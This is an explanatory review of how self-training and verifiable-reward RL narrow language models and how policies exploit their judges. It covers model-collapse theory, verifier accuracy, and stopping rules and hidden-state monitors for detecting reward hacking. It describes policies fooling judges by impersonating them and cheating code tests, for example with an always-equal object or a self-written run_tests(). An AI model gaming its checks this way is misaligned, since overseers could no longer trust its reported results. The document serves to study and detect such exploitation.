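Diversity measures computed one problem at a time also can't distinguish a perfect policy from one that answers 0 to everything, because both give one final answer to each problem. Pooling the final answers from many problems distinguishes the two, but varied answers across problems don't guarantee that a policy is still doing the task. In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, a small network had to decide which half of a six-digit input had the larger sum. Majority-vote training made it give the same answer to every input. A bonus for keeping the two answers balanced prevented this, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network sorted the inputs by a pattern unrelated to the sums.

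### Narrowing under an answer key

Diversity can shrink even if the loop has no faulty judge. In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) trained Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on maths problems, common-sense questions and short Python programs. They first fine-tuned the models on each dataset's own solutions. In every later round, the model wrote 50 answers to each problem, and they used the known answers to determine which were correct.

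One loop fine-tuned the model on its correct answers, another ran DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect ones, and a third alternated between the two methods. The table shows Mistral's accuracy after the initial fine-tuning and in each loop's best round.

| Test | Start | Fine-tuning | DPO | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 61.8% | 68.9% | 71.0% | 72.8% |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 11.6% | 15.4% | 15.3% | 17.6% |
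| Common-sense questions | 73.4% | 77.8% | 79.9% | 79.6% |
| Python programs | 35.2% | 35.8% | 37.0% | 36.4% |

Choosing the best round by its test score slightly inflates these gains, but most are clear. Accuracy tended to level off or decline after four or five rounds.

Mistral's answers became less varied in all three loops, as measured by distinct n-grams, embedding spread and the share of distinct equations. Wu and colleagues measured correct and incorrect answers separately and found that diversity fell in both groups, so the loss of varied mistakes doesn't fully explain the decline. Some of the fall in distinct equations among correct answers may be an artefact, since a larger pool of correct answers will repeat more equations. That can't explain the fall among incorrect answers, because their pool was shrinking.

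They also gave the first model up to 64 attempts at the problems it had missed and later models had solved. It solved nearly all of them, so they conclude that training mainly taught the model to select answers it could already produce. This evidence is weak for the common-sense questions, which are multiple choice, because 64 varied guesses will usually include the right option.

After training on grade-school maths, the fine-tuning and alternating loops did worse on a harder, unfamiliar set of algebra problems, but the DPO loop did better. Wu and colleagues suggest that lost diversity may limit generalisation, yet the DPO loop also lost diversity. They argue that DPO improved on easy algebra at the expense of hard algebra, citing a growing gap in accuracy between the easiest and hardest levels, measured as a fraction of accuracy on the easiest. But that fraction can grow even if accuracy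 improves at both levels. For example, if accuracy rises from 40% to 60% on easy problems and from 10% to 12% on hard ones, the fraction rises from 0.75 to 0.80.

### Does training on true answers only narrow a model?

Reinforcement learning on verified rewards, where an answer key or a program checks each answer, can narrow a model even more. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model with GRPO for 100 updates. The average number of distinct final answers in 256 samples fell from 18.2 to about 4, and the share of the most common answer rose from 51% to about 84%. Fine-tuning the same model on reference solutions left an average of 8.6 distinct answers. Both methods made single answers much more accurate.

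Many researchers think such training only makes a model more consistent at what it could already do. Their main evidence is a crossover in pass@k, where the trained model does better with one attempt but the starting model does better when both get many attempts. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this crossover. It models training as shifting probability between strategies that many problems share, and proves that once the strategies specialise, any update that raises pass@1 lowers the success rate on some problem. This leads to a crossover only if the success rate falls on the hardest problems too.

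Some of the experimental evidence is thin. *What Broke & Why* calls its result decisive because pass@1 rose by 2.1 percentage points while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. The pass@64 scores match 20 and 19 solved problems out of 30, so the fall may reflect a single problem.

Yang tested nine public models for crossovers and found statistical support for only one, and that support disappeared after correction for multiple comparisons. The limit on answer length also distorted the results, because unfinished answers counted as wrong. With 8,000 tokens allowed, one starting model ran out of space on 31% of its answers, compared with 12% for the trained version.

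Yang then allowed 32,000 tokens and used 1,060 new competition problems. Two 1.5-billion-parameter models did cross over, leading their starting model by 8 and 11 points with one attempt but trailing it by 2 points with 128 attempts. Two 7-billion-parameter models showed no reliable loss.

The losses in the smaller models came from about 3% of the problems. The starting model sometimes solved these, but the trained model never did, and it typically gave the same wrong answer to a given problem more than half the time. Most other hard problems became easier. The starting model solved each of two problems in 14 of 128 attempts, while one trained model solved the first 105 times and the second 0 times. A policy can settle on a wrong answer even when the reward is correct, so a repeated mistake doesn't prove that the judge is faulty.

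Other experiments range from a slight loss to a large gain. With 256 attempts per problem, a small maths model in *Flat-RLVR* (2026) lost the ability to solve 6.3% of problems and gained the ability to solve another 5.4%. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications for programs. The trained model beat the starting model at every number of attempts, and with 256 attempts it solved 96.3% of problems, compared with 85.7% before training. It solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and failed on 1 that the starting model solved. This is strong evidence against the view that such training can only narrow a model, at least when the starting model still has much room to improve on the task.

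### What survives a collapse

Self-rewarded training can damage the final answer, the reasoning, or both. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on competition maths with three rewards that need no answer key, then compared test scores before and after each run collapsed.

| Reward | Maths (MATH500) | Writing code (LiveCodeBench) | Understanding code (CRUX) | General questions (MMLU-Pro) |
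|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 73.4 → 2.8 | 26.2 → 24.4 | 53.0 → 52.8 | 51.1 → 50.2 |
| Self-certainty | 68.4 → 2.8 | 25.9 → 14.2 | 50.1 → 8.1 | 48.8 → 29.7 |
| Low entropy | 76.6 → 2.8 | 26.4 → 18.6 | 50.8 → 31.8 | 50.2 → 28.1 |

All three maths scores fell to 2.8%, but the policy trained with majority voting kept its other abilities almost intact. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it had mainly learned to put an agreed answer in the box used to score maths tests. The other tests don't use the box. In one example, the policy reasoned correctly but boxed 0, as the model trained on science questions also did. The two confidence rewards instead made the policy repeat itself, including on other tasks.

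The maths score after training on majority votes therefore probably understates what the policy could still work out. But the policy that Shafayat and colleagues trained this way for 1,200 steps had stopped attempting problems altogether. The runs in *Co-rewarding* lasted about 300 steps, so the damage may spread from the answer to the reasoning if training continues.

### When narrowing points to the judge

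When a problem has only one right answer, a policy's final answers have to become somewhat less varied as it improves. Suppose a policy is right half the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over five wrong answers. The entropy of its final answers is 1.50 nats. If accuracy rises to 90%, entropy falls to 0.49 because the policy makes fewer mistakes. The wording and solution methods don't have to become less varied, although they did in the experiments by Wu and colleagues.

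Narrowing is better evidence of exploitation if held-out accuracy doesn't rise with it. Even then, the policy may have stopped improving for another reason, so it helps to compare the run rewarded by a judge with one rewarded by known answers. If the run with the judge narrows much faster, the judge is probably causing narrowing that correct rewards would not. The fairest comparison is between checkpoints with equal held-out accuracy, because a more accurate policy should have fewer distinct answers.

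Yang, Xia and colleagues found that majority voting narrows output diversity faster than training on true answers does. One reason is that voting can reinforce mistakes that an answer key would leave alone. If all eight sampled answers to a problem are wrong but five of them match, an answer key gives all eight the same reward, so GRPO makes no update, while a vote rewards the five. Policies can still settle on mistakes under an answer key, as the repeated wrong answers in Yang's results show.

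The most specific evidence is what the answers have in common. Suppose 40% of a policy's answers are correct, whether tidy or muddled, but the judge accepts 90% of the tidy ones and 50% of the muddled ones. If training raises the share of tidy answers from 20% to 80%, the proxy score rises from 0.58 to 0.82 while accuracy stays at 0.40. If tidy answers were more often correct, the same shift could be a real improvement. A developer can check by labelling a sample of answers for correctness and comparing the accuracy of those with and without the spreading feature. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, that feature was commentary impersonating the judge.

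Stable diversity offers little reassurance, because a policy can fool its judge in many different wordings.

### Fewer alternatives in later rounds

Narrowing can hold back later rounds even if it began as a real improvement. The judge can only choose among answers that the policy writes, and training learns from differences between their scores. For right-or-wrong rewards, *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) gives the expected variance within a group of g answers as

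p(1 − p)(g − 1)/g,

where p is the chance that an answer earns the reward. With eight answers, the variance is 0.22 when p is 0.5 and only 0.009 when p is 0.99. If the policy has mastered the problem, nothing is lost. But if the judge is wrong and the policy earns its reward for a mistake, the policy rarely writes the alternative that could correct it.

A better judge in the next round may not help if the model now rarely produces correct answers. If training has cut the chance of a correct answer from 1% to 0.01%, the chance of getting at least one in eight samples falls from 7.7% to 0.08%. With 256 samples, it falls from 92% to 2.5%. This fits the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, where policies that continued from an over-optimised round gained little from a retrained judge.

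A hint may not be enough to recover lost solutions either. Yang tested a trained model on nine problems it no longer solved, giving it the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution by the starting model. The trained model reached the right answer in only 17% of attempts, and never on five of the nine problems.

Directly rewarding diversity creates another score to exploit. When *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) rewarded distinct four-token sequences, the policy often switched languages or added remarks about the problem's difficulty. It was less accurate on competition maths than a policy trained with ordinary GRPO.

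Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, had more success by training a separate "explorer" model to search for new answers, with a bonus for unusual correct solutions. They then fine-tuned the "student", the model they wanted to improve, on up to 500 of those solutions before training it on correctness alone. With the same number of training steps, the student beat ordinary training on both pass@1 and pass@64. The explorer's solutions were filtered with an answer key. In a loop without one, the student would also learn from any unusual answers that the judge wrongly accepted.

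## What do model-collapse studies add?

A model's output can lose variety even when no judge scores it. In studies of model collapse, researchers train each generative model on samples from the previous one, and each repetition is called a generation. In the basic version nobody selects the samples, so the studies show how much variety is lost through this repeated training alone. Later versions add a selector, which brings them close to self-training.

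### Copying without a judge

Suppose real data follow a normal distribution with variance σ². A researcher draws n values, fits a normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, draws n new values from the fit, and repeats.

The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. Measured from the true mean, that average would be σ² in expectation. But the sample mean misses the true mean by σ²/n in squared distance, so the expected estimate is σ² − σ²/n. The next generation starts from this smaller variance. After t generations,

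expected variance = σ² × (1 − 1/n)^t ≈ σ² × e^(−t/n).

With n = 100, about 37% of the variance remains after 100 generations. With n = 1,000, about 90% remains.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias and keeps the expected variance at σ². Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that the variance still falls to zero with probability 1. This happens because estimation errors multiply. If the variance is equally likely to rise or fall by half, its average stays the same, but one rise and one fall leave only 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of it. With n = 100, the median run keeps about 36% of its variance after 100 generations, while a few runs with growing variance keep the average at σ².

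Rare cases tend to disappear first. A case with probability q is missing from n samples with probability (1 − q)^n, so a one-in-100 case has a 37% chance of being missing from 100 samples. If each new model copies its sample's frequencies exactly, a missing case never returns, and eventually only one case remains. Shumailov and colleagues show that each case's chance of being the one that remains equals its original probability.

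Suppose a policy gives the correct answer to the baker's problem, 22, on 40% of attempts, and a developer keeps refitting it to its own unscored answers. It has a 40% chance of ending up always answering 22. Over many such problems, average accuracy would stay near 40%, but each problem would end up with only one answer. Copying removes alternatives without favouring right or wrong ones, whereas selecting answers with a judge favours some over others. A majority vote, for example, tends to favour the most common answer.

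### The founding language-model experiment

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter language model, on Wikipedia articles. They then prompted the model with each 64-token block of the training text to generate the next 64 tokens, producing a synthetic dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset, continued this process for nine generations, and repeated the experiment five times.

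They tested every model on real text the models had not trained on, using perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. The first model scored 34, which means it was roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. Perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points when no original data was kept. When each generation kept a random 10% of the original data, the damage was minor, but those models also trained for ten passes instead of five.

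Later models produced more and more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, as expected if rare cases were disappearing. But they also produced some passages that the first model would almost never have written. By the ninth generation, a prompt about church towers led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Unusual output therefore doesn't show that a model has retained the rare cases in the real data.

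The researchers generated each new dataset with beam search, which probably added to the narrowing. Beam search looks for the most probable continuation, so each dataset contained too much typical text from the start.

### Replacing real data or adding to it

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) is the main reply to the earlier experiments, most of which replaced the old data in every generation. Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept the real data and all earlier synthetic data, and added each new batch to them.

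"Is Model Collapse Inevitable?" (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) analyzes linear regression, where a model learns to predict a number from d inputs. Each generation contributes T examples with noise of variance σ², and the first model's expected error is σ²d/(T − d − 1). If each generation's data replaces the earlier data, every generation adds that same amount of error, so the error after n generations is n times as large. If the data accumulates, generation i supplies only 1/i of the training data when it is added, so its noise has a weight of 1/i and adds 1/i² as much squared error. Because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times the first model's.

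The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's. In the middle column, the dataset grows as fast as it does under accumulation, but the latest model generates all of it.

| Generations | Replacement | Replacement with a growing dataset | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

More synthetic data slows the growth in error, but only accumulating data across generations stops it. Fitting a normal distribution gives a similar result. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the limit of the expected variance under accumulation as sin(π/√n)/(π/√n) times the original, where n is the number of samples per generation. With n = 100, the expected variance stays above about 98% of the original, however many generations follow.

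Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The table shows the loss on held-out stories, in nats per token.

| Model | First generation | Fourth, accumulation | Fourth, replacement | Tenth, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| The same, sampled at temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
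| Llama 2, 126 million parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not reported |

A low temperature makes probable tokens even more likely to be sampled. It greatly increased the damage under replacement, which supports the suspicion about beam search, but did almost no harm under accumulation.

The small improvements under accumulation may come from longer training rather than anything new in the synthetic stories. Each model made one pass through its data, so models with more data trained for more steps. More training did help on a smaller dataset, where three passes instead of one cut the first-generation loss from 2.56 to 1.99. The "real" stories also came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment is weak evidence about the rare cases in human writing. In another experiment, with images of faces, error still rose slowly under accumulation, and details such as glasses largely disappeared.

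Whether accumulation prevents collapse depends partly on how collapse is defined. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers, including any increase in error, unlimited growth in error, vanishing variance and the loss of rare cases. In one disputed experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The original researchers called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who required unlimited growth in error, did not.

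Schaeffer and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the accumulation paper, also argue that replacement is unrealistic because developers of large models keep adding to their training data. This is a reasonable objection to forecasts about models trained on the web, but *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that a model trained on accumulated data can still be worse than one trained only on real data. According to *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), a model can learn entirely from another model's output without collapsing if the other model learns only from stable sources.

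Self-training is often closer to replacing old data than to accumulating it. Many loops train each round only on the latest policy's answers and discard the earlier ones, although the policy keeps its weights between rounds instead of starting again.

### Adding a selector

Image generators often show a user four pictures, and the one the user picks may end up in a later training set. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) models this process. In each generation, the model produces K outputs, a selector picks one with probability proportional to e^reward, and the next model learns to imitate the selected outputs.

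If K is large, each generation multiplies the probability of every output by e^reward and then rescales. After t generations the factor is e^(t × reward), which gives the optimal policy under a KL penalty with β = 1/t. Imitating the selected outputs therefore has the same effect as reinforcement learning with a penalty that weakens every generation, even though training never uses the rewards themselves or the rejected outputs. After 10 generations β is 0.1, and the tidy wrong answer to the baker's problem is 2.7 times as likely as the tidy correct one if they started out equally likely. After 50 generations it is about 150 times as likely.

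Ferbach and colleagues prove that the outputs converge on whatever earns the highest reward, and that the variance of the reward approaches zero. They tested this with a model that generates small images in ten classes. When the selector favoured images that a classifier recognised as airplanes, the model eventually produced almost nothing else. When it favoured images that the classifier was confident about, regardless of class, some classes still displaced others. The classifier was evidently more confident about some classes, and selection amplified that difference.

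Mixing in real data limits the effect. If a fixed share s of the training data is real in every generation, a perfectly fitted model gives every real case at least s times its original probability. In the image experiment, when one-third of the data was selected and two-thirds was real, the classes stayed about equally common, while the average reward rose and then levelled off. There is also a proven limit on the KL divergence from the real data, but it applies only if selected outputs make up less than 1/K of the mixture, where K is the number of outputs each one is chosen from. For example, if one-sixth of the data is selected and each selection is made from four outputs, the limit is 0.92 nats.

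Accumulating data across generations protects against copying errors but not against a biased selector, because the share of real data keeps shrinking even though none are removed. Qiao and colleagues prove that if a selector always favours outputs near one target, the variance under accumulation falls to zero, roughly in proportion to t^(−ψ), where t is the number of generations and ψ depends on how strict the selection is. With ψ = 0.5, about 10% of the variance would remain after 100 generations. To prevent this loss, the share of real data has to stay fixed.

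They also tested selectors that compared generated images with a small, unrepresentative set of real ones. After ten generations on the same ten-class dataset, two of three existing selection methods had produced worse images than random selection, but on faces all three did better than random. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that a little real data may not help against a deliberately corrupted selector.

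### How good does a verifier have to be?

A verifier is a judge that accepts or rejects each output. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, derived how accurate it must be in a simple case with two possible labels and unlimited synthetic data. Let T be the share of correct labels it accepts and F the share of wrong ones. Training succeeds completely if the generator's error rate is below

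T / (T + F),

and fails completely if it is above. At this threshold, half of the accepted labels are correct. A verifier that accepts everything has a threshold of 0.5, while one that rejects every wrong label has a threshold of 1.

For Zhou's judge of grade-school maths answers, the acceptance rates before training give a threshold of 60% wrong answers, but 79% of the policy's answers were wrong. As the judge's false-positive rate rose during training, the threshold fell to about 52%. The comparison is rough because wrong answers to a maths problem can differ, whereas with only two possible labels all wrong answers are the same.

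In practice the change is gradual. Feng and colleagues trained a small model to calculate the eigenvalues of matrices, and about 20% of its answers were accurate to within 1%. A new model trained on 10 million unverified answers did worse than the original. With perfect verification, accuracy nearly doubled. The new model overtook the original once the threshold reached about 0.65, equivalent to a verifier that accepts every correct answer and 54% of wrong ones. An imperfect verifier can therefore be useful if its errors are random, as they were here, but they are not random when a policy exploits the verifier.

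The same paper gives a reason to test a verifier on the generator's own output. Llama 3 wrote better news summaries than Llama 2, but when it selected among Llama 2's summaries, the model trained on its selections was about as good as one trained on a random selection. Llama 2's selections from its own summaries produced a better model. These comparisons used ROUGE, a word-overlap metric, so they may not reflect what readers prefer.

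Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied many rounds of self-training with a biased verifier. They prove for linear regression that the model converges on the verifier's central estimate rather than the truth, and that stricter selection only speeds up this convergence. For example, if the true value is 0, the verifier's central estimate is 0.5, and each round halves the model's distance from that estimate, the model's error approaches 0.5 instead of 0.

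| Round | Model's estimate | Distance from the verifier's estimate | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.41 |

The model improves in every round by the verifier's standard. Its real error falls for two rounds and then rises towards 0.5. Overoptimization produces the same pattern, although here no policy has searched for the verifier's weaknesses. If the model had started at 2 instead, its real error would have fallen steadily and levelled off at 0.5, so a plateau can also reflect the verifier's bias.

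Experiments by Yi and colleagues fit this account. They trained an image model on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the 10% of its own images that a verifier rated most realistic. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real digits, the images came close in quality to those of a model trained on all 60,000. With verifiers trained on fewer digits, quality plateaued early or declined. The successful loop drew on the knowledge of a verifier that had learned from 120 times as many real images as the model.

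### Measuring lost information

A developer can measure the loss of rare cases without a judge by calculating how probable held-out human-written text is under each round's model. Shumailov and colleagues did this with perplexity. But the average can hide a serious decline on rare cases, so it is better to report them separately. If 1% of test cases become 100 times less probable and the rest don't change, the log loss on that 1% rises by 4.6 nats, while the average over all cases rises by only 0.046.

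Another method is to sample from the model and check which known rare cases still appear. A case with a probability of one in 1,000 has a 5% chance of being absent from 3,000 samples, so its absence is fairly good evidence that it has become rarer. But if the developer checks 100 such cases, about five will be missing by chance. Measures of spread are a poor substitute for these checks. In *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024), adding more synthetic data moved the distribution further from the original while its spread stayed about the same.

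Neither method can show whether a policy has exploited its judge. Suppose half the held-out human answers to the baker's problem are 22 and half are 32. A policy that gives each answer half the time has an average loss of 0.69 nats on them. If training raises the probability of either answer to 90%, the loss rises to 1.20 nats. Either change moves the policy away from the human answers, but only one makes it more accurate. If the developer keeps only the correct human answers, the loss falls to 0.11 nats for the better policy and rises to 2.30 for the worse one, but the developer is then checking the policy against known answers.

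Mixing in real data makes exploitation even harder to see in the likelihood. A model could write like the real data half the time and, the other half, produce worthless text that its judge overrates. Its loss on a real document would be at most ln 2 (0.69 nats) higher than that of a model that always writes like the real data. Over a 200-token document, that is at most about 0.0035 nats per token, which a developer could easily miss.

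### What carries over to preference training

The finding about missing cases applies most directly to self-training, because even a better judge cannot reward a correct answer that the policy no longer produces. The results on selection also apply to loops that fine-tune a policy on its highest-scoring answers, which is almost exactly the process Ferbach and colleagues analysed. Their finding about real data is consistent with the four-round experiment by Wolf and colleagues, where restarting from the original model led to the least exploitation. In both cases, an outside input, either real data or the original model, limits how far errors can build up.

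The rates in model-collapse studies do not carry over to iterative self-training. The factor 1 − 1/n describes a distribution fitted from scratch to n samples, whereas a policy usually changes a little at a time and shares its parameters across many problems. The π²/6 limit assumes linear regression and unselected data, so a developer who keeps old answers but lets a biased judge choose the new ones cannot rely on it. These studies also leave out the rejected answers that DPO uses, so they do not cover the risk that probability moves to answers the judge has never scored.

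Most model-collapse studies count any departure from the real data as damage, but preference training is meant to change how the model writes. A higher loss on ordinary human text may only mean that the model has stopped reproducing common human mistakes.

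## Which signals give early warning, and how often are they wrong?

KL divergence, output diversity and the loss on human text also change in healthy training runs, so an alarm based on any of them will sometimes stop a run that was going well. To judge an alarm, a developer needs to know how many runs that exploit the proxy it catches, how many healthy runs it flags, how early it goes off and what resources it requires.

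Suppose a developer does 100 training runs, and in 20 of them the policy learns to exploit its judge. A detector raises an alarm in 16 of those 20 runs (80%) and in 8 of the 80 healthy ones, a false-alarm rate of 10%. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are right, is 16 out of 24, or 67%. Precision also depends on how common exploitation is. If the policy exploited its judge in only 5 of the 100 runs, about 30% of the same detector's alarms would be right.

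Lead time is the number of training steps from the alarm to the point where held-out quality starts to fall. If quality starts to fall at step 340, an alarm at step 300 has a lead time of 40 steps. An alarm at step 360 has a lead time of −20 steps, so the developer has to go back to an earlier checkpoint. Each check requires labels and computing time, and a false alarm can stop a run that would have kept improving.

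### Stopping rules in a simulation

In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared several stopping rules on most of these measures by simulating a computing cluster that runs fine-tuning jobs for many customers. In the main test, about 80% of the 200 jobs used RLHF, and about 60% of those exploited the reward model. The table gives averages over five simulations.

| Rule | Exploiting runs caught | False alarms | Precision | Planned computing saved |
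|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop every RLHF run halfway | 100% | 64.5% | 57.1% | 46.5% |
| Stop when the training loss levels off | 38.3% | 24.7% | 57.0% | 3.2% |
| Stop after two falls in a row in the held-out score | 99.3% | 1.5% | 98.3% | 9.9% |

Of the RLHF runs, 57.1% exploited the reward model, so stopping every run would be right 57.1% of the time. The rule based on a plateau in the training loss did no better, so it was almost useless for telling which runs were exploiting the reward model.

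A rule that stops every RLHF run has a 100% false-alarm rate among healthy RLHF runs, but Zhang and colleagues report that rate as 64.5%. Their figure makes sense if the healthy group also includes jobs that used other training methods, which this rule does not stop. If so, the held-out rule's false-alarm rate among healthy RLHF runs alone would be about 2.3% instead of 1.5%, which is still low.

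The simulation used formulas, not trained models, to generate the learning curves and determine which runs counted as exploiting. In those runs, the held-out score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell. In healthy runs it kept rising, apart from noise. The training loss levelled off at the same stage in both. Because the formulas ensured that the held-out score could distinguish exploiting runs from healthy ones and the loss could not, the experiment mainly measures how well the held-out rule works despite noise. Zhang and colleagues say that a test on real training records is the main validation still missing.

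The rule became less accurate as noise in the held-out score increased. With a standard deviation of 0.05, it caught 88.9% of exploiting runs and had a false-alarm rate of 7.2%. At 0.08, it caught 77.4% and had a false-alarm rate of 11.6%. If the score is the share of problems solved and is near 50%, these noise levels correspond to testing on about 100 and 39 problems. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) mentions an evaluation whose ranking changed when it grew from 36 samples to 500.

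Precision was still 89.1% when only 20% of the RLHF runs were exploiting, but it would fall further if exploitation were rarer. Even if every exploiting run were caught, precision at the same 2.4% false-alarm rate would be 69% if 5% of runs were exploiting and 30% if 1% were.

The rule also gives no advance warning. It checked each RLHF run after every 15% of training, so the second fall came at least 15% of the run after the peak. Checking every 5% increased the compute saved from 9.9% to 24.1%. Stopping after a single fall ends runs sooner, but it ended 127 runs when only about 92 were exploiting the proxy. Waiting for three falls ended only 57.

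A rule triggered only by a drop in the held-out score would also miss exploitation that leaves accuracy flat, as in Zhou's main experiment. To catch it, a developer has to compare the held-out score with the judge's score.

### Signals that might move first

An earlier alarm requires a signal that changes before held-out quality does. The reward can't be relied on for this, since Verma describes one that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. When the reward and the held-out score diverge, the book recommends looking at the separate parts of the reward and auditing the policy's behaviour. It also reports that a search agent made excessive tool calls when nothing in the reward discouraged them. Counting such actions takes little compute and needs no labels. But the count gives early warning only if it rises before accuracy falls, and does so much more often in exploiting runs than in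 healthy ones.

Answer length is another measure that is easy to compute. In the three of Zhou's five Gemma runs where the judge's pass rate rose, the share of answers cut off at the length limit rose from 14% to between 40% and 44%. In the other two runs, it ended at 12% and 23%. Length therefore distinguished the runs where the pass rate rose, but the two rose together, so there is no evidence that length gives early warning. In the Qwen experiments, the wrong answers that fooled the judge became shorter on average, so an alarm for growing length would have missed them.

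Even a direct measurement of the judge's accuracy can raise a false alarm. He et al. trained small Qwen models on the Countdown number puzzle, with the policy checking its own answers. Around step 200 the rewards became less accurate, which they interpret as the policy trying to exploit its verifier. Accuracy then recovered and settled above 0.5, and the true reward rose throughout, so stopping at the first drop would have ended a run that was still improving.

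### Monitoring hidden states

A policy's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes internally at each token, might reveal exploitation that is hard to see in the text. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) sorted 16 answers to each of 100 prompts by hand, eight that exploited the reward model and eight normal ones. They measured the similarity between the answers' average hidden states in Llama 3 8B, on a scale where 1 means that two lists point in the same direction. The similarity was 0.67 among exploiting answers, 0.75 among normal ones and 0.45 between the two groups.

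The groups clearly differ on average, but we can't tell from these figures how many answers a detector would misclassify. Part of the difference may also be visible in the text itself. In one of the paper's examples, the policy had learned to apologise because the reward model scored apologies higher, and a word search would also find that.

Huang and colleagues also ran the same answers through the policy at steps 60, 120, 180 and 240 and found that the hidden states changed considerably. A detector fitted early in training could therefore be less accurate on the later policy.

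In November, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tested this directly in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*. They used GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model, on programming problems where a program could cheat the tests, for example by returning an object that counts as equal to anything. Another language model wrote examples of using an exploit, considering one but solving the problem honestly, and never considering one. The researchers ran these examples through the original model, which rarely cheated, and trained a monitor on its hidden states. They then froze the monitor and applied it to a version of the model that had learned to cheat during 360 steps of reinforcement learning.

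On 553 answers from the later model, the monitor flagged every answer that contained a known exploit and 14 that did not. Some of those 14 may not be mistakes, because a language model found exploit-related reasoning in ten of them. In one of the ten, the reasoning settled on an exploit but the answer ended before any code. The monitor did better than two simpler detectors trained on the same examples.

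This is good evidence that a monitor can keep working throughout a training run, but it comes from one model, one run and types of cheating the researchers already knew about. This kind of monitor may be less useful for catching an honest-looking mistake, such as a wrong sum, because the policy can make one without reasoning about the judge.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu also found that hidden states began to resemble those seen during cheating before the first token they had labelled as cheating. This could help to interrupt a single answer, but the warning comes only some tokens ahead rather than training steps ahead.

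### Forecasts made before training

The earliest possible warning comes from Zhou's risk score, which can be calculated before training starts. The score is the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted by the judge, or the judge's false-positive rate times the share of wrong answers. Calculating it requires a batch of answers and an answer key.

The score correctly ranked Zhou's settings by severity of exploitation. For instance, a Llama model that accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers showed much weaker exploitation. Test difficulty predicted severity less well. On hard competition problems, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model got 63.7% right when it could reason freely, and the gap before training was only 0.086.

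However, the risk score is almost the same as the judge–reference gap at the start. In the main grade-school maths experiment, both were about 0.51. The score is better at identifying verdicts that are already bad than at predicting how much worse they will get. An 8-billion-parameter judge started with a false-positive rate of 0.44 and a risk score of about 0.30, well below the smaller judge's. After training, its false-positive rate was 0.93, the highest of the three sizes tested. The score also can't predict the outcome of an individual run. All five Gemma runs started from the same model with a score of about 0.41, but only three went wrong.

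He et al. propose a test in which a model trains briefly on its own majority votes. The Model Collapse Step is the step at which the accuracy of the rewards falls below 1%. With settings chosen to speed up the collapse, seven models reached it after 14 to 195 steps. Models that lasted longer tended to gain more from later training on true answers. Testing all seven models took 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for training them on true answers.

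It therefore helps a developer choose a starting model, but it doesn't predict when a given loop will begin to exploit its judge. The step itself depends heavily on the training settings, so only the ranking of models is likely to hold under other settings. He and colleagues say the test needs no known answers, although measuring reward accuracy ordinarily requires them.

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) try to forecast directly when exploitation will begin. They define its onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers exploit a known loophole. In their main setting, the prompt says that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution, but never shows the function. The policy can write its own version that passes any solution.

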